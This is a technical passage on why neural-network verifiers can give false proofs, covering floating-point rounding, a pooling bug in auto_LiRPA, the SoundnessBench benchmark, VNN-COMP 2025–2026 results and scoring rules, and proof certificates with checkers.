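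Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, where a bound holds for the network's full-precision output, from practical soundness, where it holds for the output the deployed network computes. Szász et al. prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants, and report that none of the verifiers they tested was practically sound. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown that rounding can invalidate a complete verifier's guarantee. Both papers report failures found by deliberate search, so they show that proofs in real arithmetic can fail on deployed networks, but not how often this happens by accident.

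### Outward rounding, higher precision and safety thresholds

Outward rounding protects the verifier's own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, instead of to the nearest number. In the sum with reversed signs, this gives a lower bound of about −1.6·10⁻⁷ instead of +8·10⁻⁸, which prevents the false proof. But it also makes bounds looser. For the original sum, adding from left to right and rounding down gives −8·10⁻⁸, so the verifier fails to prove a true property. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, the kind of guarantee that outward rounding provides, but only for runs on a CPU.

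Higher precision makes the errors smaller. α,β-CROWN can run with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and 64 bits give the five-term sum correctly to several digits, but the same failure can recur with much smaller terms. A more precise verifier can also prove margins that are too small for a 32-bit network to preserve, such as the 2·10⁻⁸ in the example.

A safety threshold can account for errors in both the verifier and the deployed network. Suppose the verifier's computed lower bound L is wrong by at most e₁, and the deployed margin differs from the exact one by at most e₂. The exact margin is then at least L − e₁, and the deployed margin is at least L − e₁ − e₂. If the verifier returns "proved" only when L exceeds e₁ + e₂, any property it proves also holds for the deployed network.

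The hard part is finding e₁ and e₂. For a 32-bit sum of n terms tᵢ, added in any order, a standard estimate of the largest possible error is

(n − 1) · 6·10⁻⁸ · Σ|tᵢ|.

For the five-term sum this is about 4.8·10⁻⁷, so we can't trust either sign in the table. For 3,072 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, it is about 0.02. A network contains many such sums, and later layers can magnify earlier errors, so a threshold that covers the worst case may be too strict to be useful. Choosing a small threshold such as 10⁻⁴ without this calculation reduces the risk of a wrong answer but doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

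The 2020 paper on floating-point error recommends modelling the exact floating-point behaviour of both the verifier and the deployed program. It also suggests using quantised networks that avoid floating point. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no total is too large to store. For floating-point networks, Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes significantly more computation than theoretical soundness.

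### Programming errors

A bug can cause far larger errors than rounding does. auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN, had a bug in average pooling, an operation that replaces each small window of an image with its mean. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so when a network used a different step, it returned unsound bounds without warning.

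NeuralSAT used the same library, so the two verifiers could agree on a false proof. Comparing tools can also fail when they share no code, because a false proof is exposed only if someone finds a counterexample. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark, and no participant found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of the vision-transformer benchmark, while the next-best tool reported 123. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the competition had no counterexample to test them against.

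ACT checks for unsound bounds by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the results with the bounds it computed. If a verifier computed an upper bound of 1.5 for z1 in the example network, running the network at (1, 1), where z1 = 2, would expose the error. Bounds that pass this check may still be wrong, because the samples may miss the inputs that violate them.

### SoundnessBench

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built test cases in which a counterexample certainly exists but is very hard to find. A verifier that answers "proved" on one of them must have a bug. They made the cases as follows:

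1. For each network, draw 20 random inputs and give each one of two classes at random. For ten of them, plant a counterexample near a corner of the surrounding box, by moving every coordinate by 98% to 100% of ε.
2. Train the network to misclassify each planted point, but stop pushing once the wrong class leads by 0.01. A larger lead would make the point easier for an attack to find.
3. At the same time, use adversarial training to make the network classify the rest of every box correctly. Train on attacks from the last 300 epochs together, because repairing the latest weak point often reopens an older one.
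4. Attack the finished network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with a separate collection of attacks. Keep only the planted counterexamples that every attack misses.

The reused attacks were essential in tests on one architecture, where training on only the latest attack produced no hidden counterexamples. The full method left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, including convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers. On two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly, although the boxes had radii of 0.5 and 0.2.

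The other ten instances per network have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. The table shows how many properties with a planted counterexample each verifier reported as proved.

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
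| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 7 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 4 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Tanh | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision transformer | 19 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | All supported types | 0 |
| PyRAT | All supported types | 0 |

The average-pooling failures exposed the auto_LiRPA bug, which the library's developers then fixed. Marabou's developers suspected that its use of Gurobi's quadratic solver caused its errors, but the exact cause remained unknown. No verifier gave a false proof on the fully connected networks or the plain convolutional ones with ReLUs.

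Finding no false proofs is weaker evidence that a verifier is sound if the verifier proves very little. PyRAT, for example, proved none of the average-pooling instances that had no planted counterexample, so it may have been too weak to produce a false proof on those that had one.

The benchmark also misses small bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately shrank the input region and intermediate bounds in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and had to shrink them by 26% to 50%, depending on the network, before either tool gave a false proof. A much smaller change puts the planted point outside the region, so with less shrinking the tools probably ran out of time before finishing a false proof. Rounding errors are smaller still, and SoundnessBench is not designed to detect them.

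VNN-COMP has since adopted versions of the benchmark. In 2025 every instance had a counterexample, according to the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, so any "proved" answer was probably due to a bug. The 2026 version has 60 instances, and the properties in some of them appear to hold, because five tools each proved 14 instances.

| Tool | Proved | Valid counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
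| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |

A verifier can incur a penalty for either a false proof or an invalid counterexample, so these penalty totals don't show that α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT proved anything false.

A second benchmark, SAT ReLU, also has known answers. It consists of networks that encode 100 random logical formulas, half of which have a solution. Four tools answered all 100 correctly.

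### When a counterexample counts

For most other benchmarks, nobody knows the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. Whether a proof counts as wrong therefore also depends on the definition of "valid".

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's constraints by up to a fixed tolerance, to allow for rounding. A tolerance on the inputs enlarges the input region, which changes the problem. For example, the claim N ≤ 2 is true on the square, but with an input tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the point (1.0001, 0) would count as part of the square, and N is 2.0002 there. One tool could then prove the claim while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct under the rules.

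Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter procedure for 2026:

- The input must lie inside the original region, with no tolerance.
- The organisers ignore any output that the tool reports and run the network themselves on a CPU, with a fixed version of the standard ONNX software.
- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and tools that claimed a proof receive a penalty.
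- If the output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the counterexample goes into a separate class. It earns full points but can't count against another tool's proof.

Under these rules, the point (1.0001, 0) is invalid. The point (1, 0) is inside the square and gives N = 2. This is not above 2, but it is within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, so the point would fall into the separate class. Opposite answers can therefore still both earn points in a borderline case, but the organisers no longer treat such a counterexample as proof that the property is false.

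Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Their reference run also rounds its calculations, so a counterexample very close to the boundary could change class with a different version of the software. Fixing the version makes the competition's decisions reproducible, but it doesn't show whether such a counterexample is valid in exact arithmetic.

### Incorrect results in VNN-COMP 2026

The organisers counted incorrect results in the main track under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. A tool lost 150 points for each of these results and gained 10 for each correct answer.

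| Tool | Incorrect results | Benchmarks concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 in safeNLP, the rest in 16 others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in safeNLP, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in safeNLP, 4 in three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 in the benchmark on sheared digits, 3 in ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

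These numbers include invalid and missing counterexamples, so they are not a count of false proofs. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples made them invalid, and the tool received credit for none of them. A user who ran the network on these counterexamples would notice the problem at once.

A low count doesn't establish soundness either. SobolBox samples the network and searches for its extreme outputs, then answers "unsat" if the range it has found contains no violation. The true range may be wider, and the tool's developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs because no tool had found a counterexample to them.

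Five tools, including Vibecheck, had no incorrect results. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 instances without a penalty, which is good evidence that it has no common bugs, but it could still have a rare one.

### Proof certificates

Tests cover only some of a verifier's answers. The verifier can also record its reasoning for an individual proof in a proof certificate, and a separate, much simpler program called a proof checker confirms each step. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that developers then have to verify only the checker.

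Marabou can produce such certificates. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), by Isac, Barrett and colleagues, describes them as trees. Each branching point is a case split, and each leaf is a case the verifier has ruled out. For every leaf, the certificate gives multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an impossible inequality. Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints contradict each other.

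For P, the query assumes N > 2.5, and a certificate needs three leaves.

| Case | Constraints to combine | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| z1 < 0 | N = a2 and a2 ≤ 2 | N ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 < 0 | N = x1 + x2, x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 | N ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | N = 2·x1 and twice x1 ≤ 1 | N ≤ 2 |

In each case, subtracting the consequence from N > 2.5 gives 0 > 0.5, which is impossible. The first case also needs a lemma that a2 ≤ 2, which holds because x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ −1 imply z2 ≤ 2. The certificate has to include this step because the checker can't accept the bound without proof.

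The checker walks through the tree and computes linear combinations. It never divides, so its arithmetic is more stable than the verifier's. If rounding has led the verifier to close a case wrongly, the check fails at that leaf and the user receives a warning.

The main obstacle to checking "unsat" answers is the size of the proofs. A counterexample is a short certificate for "sat", but a method that gave every "unsat" answer a short certificate would prove that NP equals coNP, which most researchers expect is false. Verifiers also tend to record many lemmas as they run. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the resulting proofs as extremely large. Its best algorithm made them 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%.

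Producing a certificate also slows the verifier down. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), large proofs take up memory, and the verifier has to switch off optimisations that the proof format doesn't support. The paper proposes proving the property for a simpler network that over-approximates the original.

Marabou's own proof checker is part of Marabou and written in C++, so it could have the same kinds of rounding and programming errors as the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a version written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This let the developers prove properties of the checker itself, including the mathematics behind its use of Farkas's lemma. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network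 Verification* (2023), let users trade reliability for speed by accepting some parts of a proof unchecked.

Work on certificates has spread beyond Marabou. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who also developed NeuralSAT, published *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* at NeurIPS 2025. Ladner and colleagues describe this paper as part of a growing field, and their long-term goal is for VNN-COMP to require certificates for "unsat" answers.

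Bound propagation already produces much of the data for a certificate. A verifier could save the final slopes α and multipliers β for each closed case. A checker could then recompute the bound with outward rounding in one backward pass, without repeating the search for good values. The checker would also have to check the intermediate bounds in the same way. A certificate with hundreds of thousands of cases would still be large.

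Even a fully checked certificate depends on a program correctly translating the network file into the equations the checker starts from. If the program misreads an average-pooling layer, even a valid proof will be about the wrong network. Checking the certificate also won't detect that the user stated the wrong property. The proof covers only the network as computed in exact arithmetic, unless it accounts for rounding in the deployed network.
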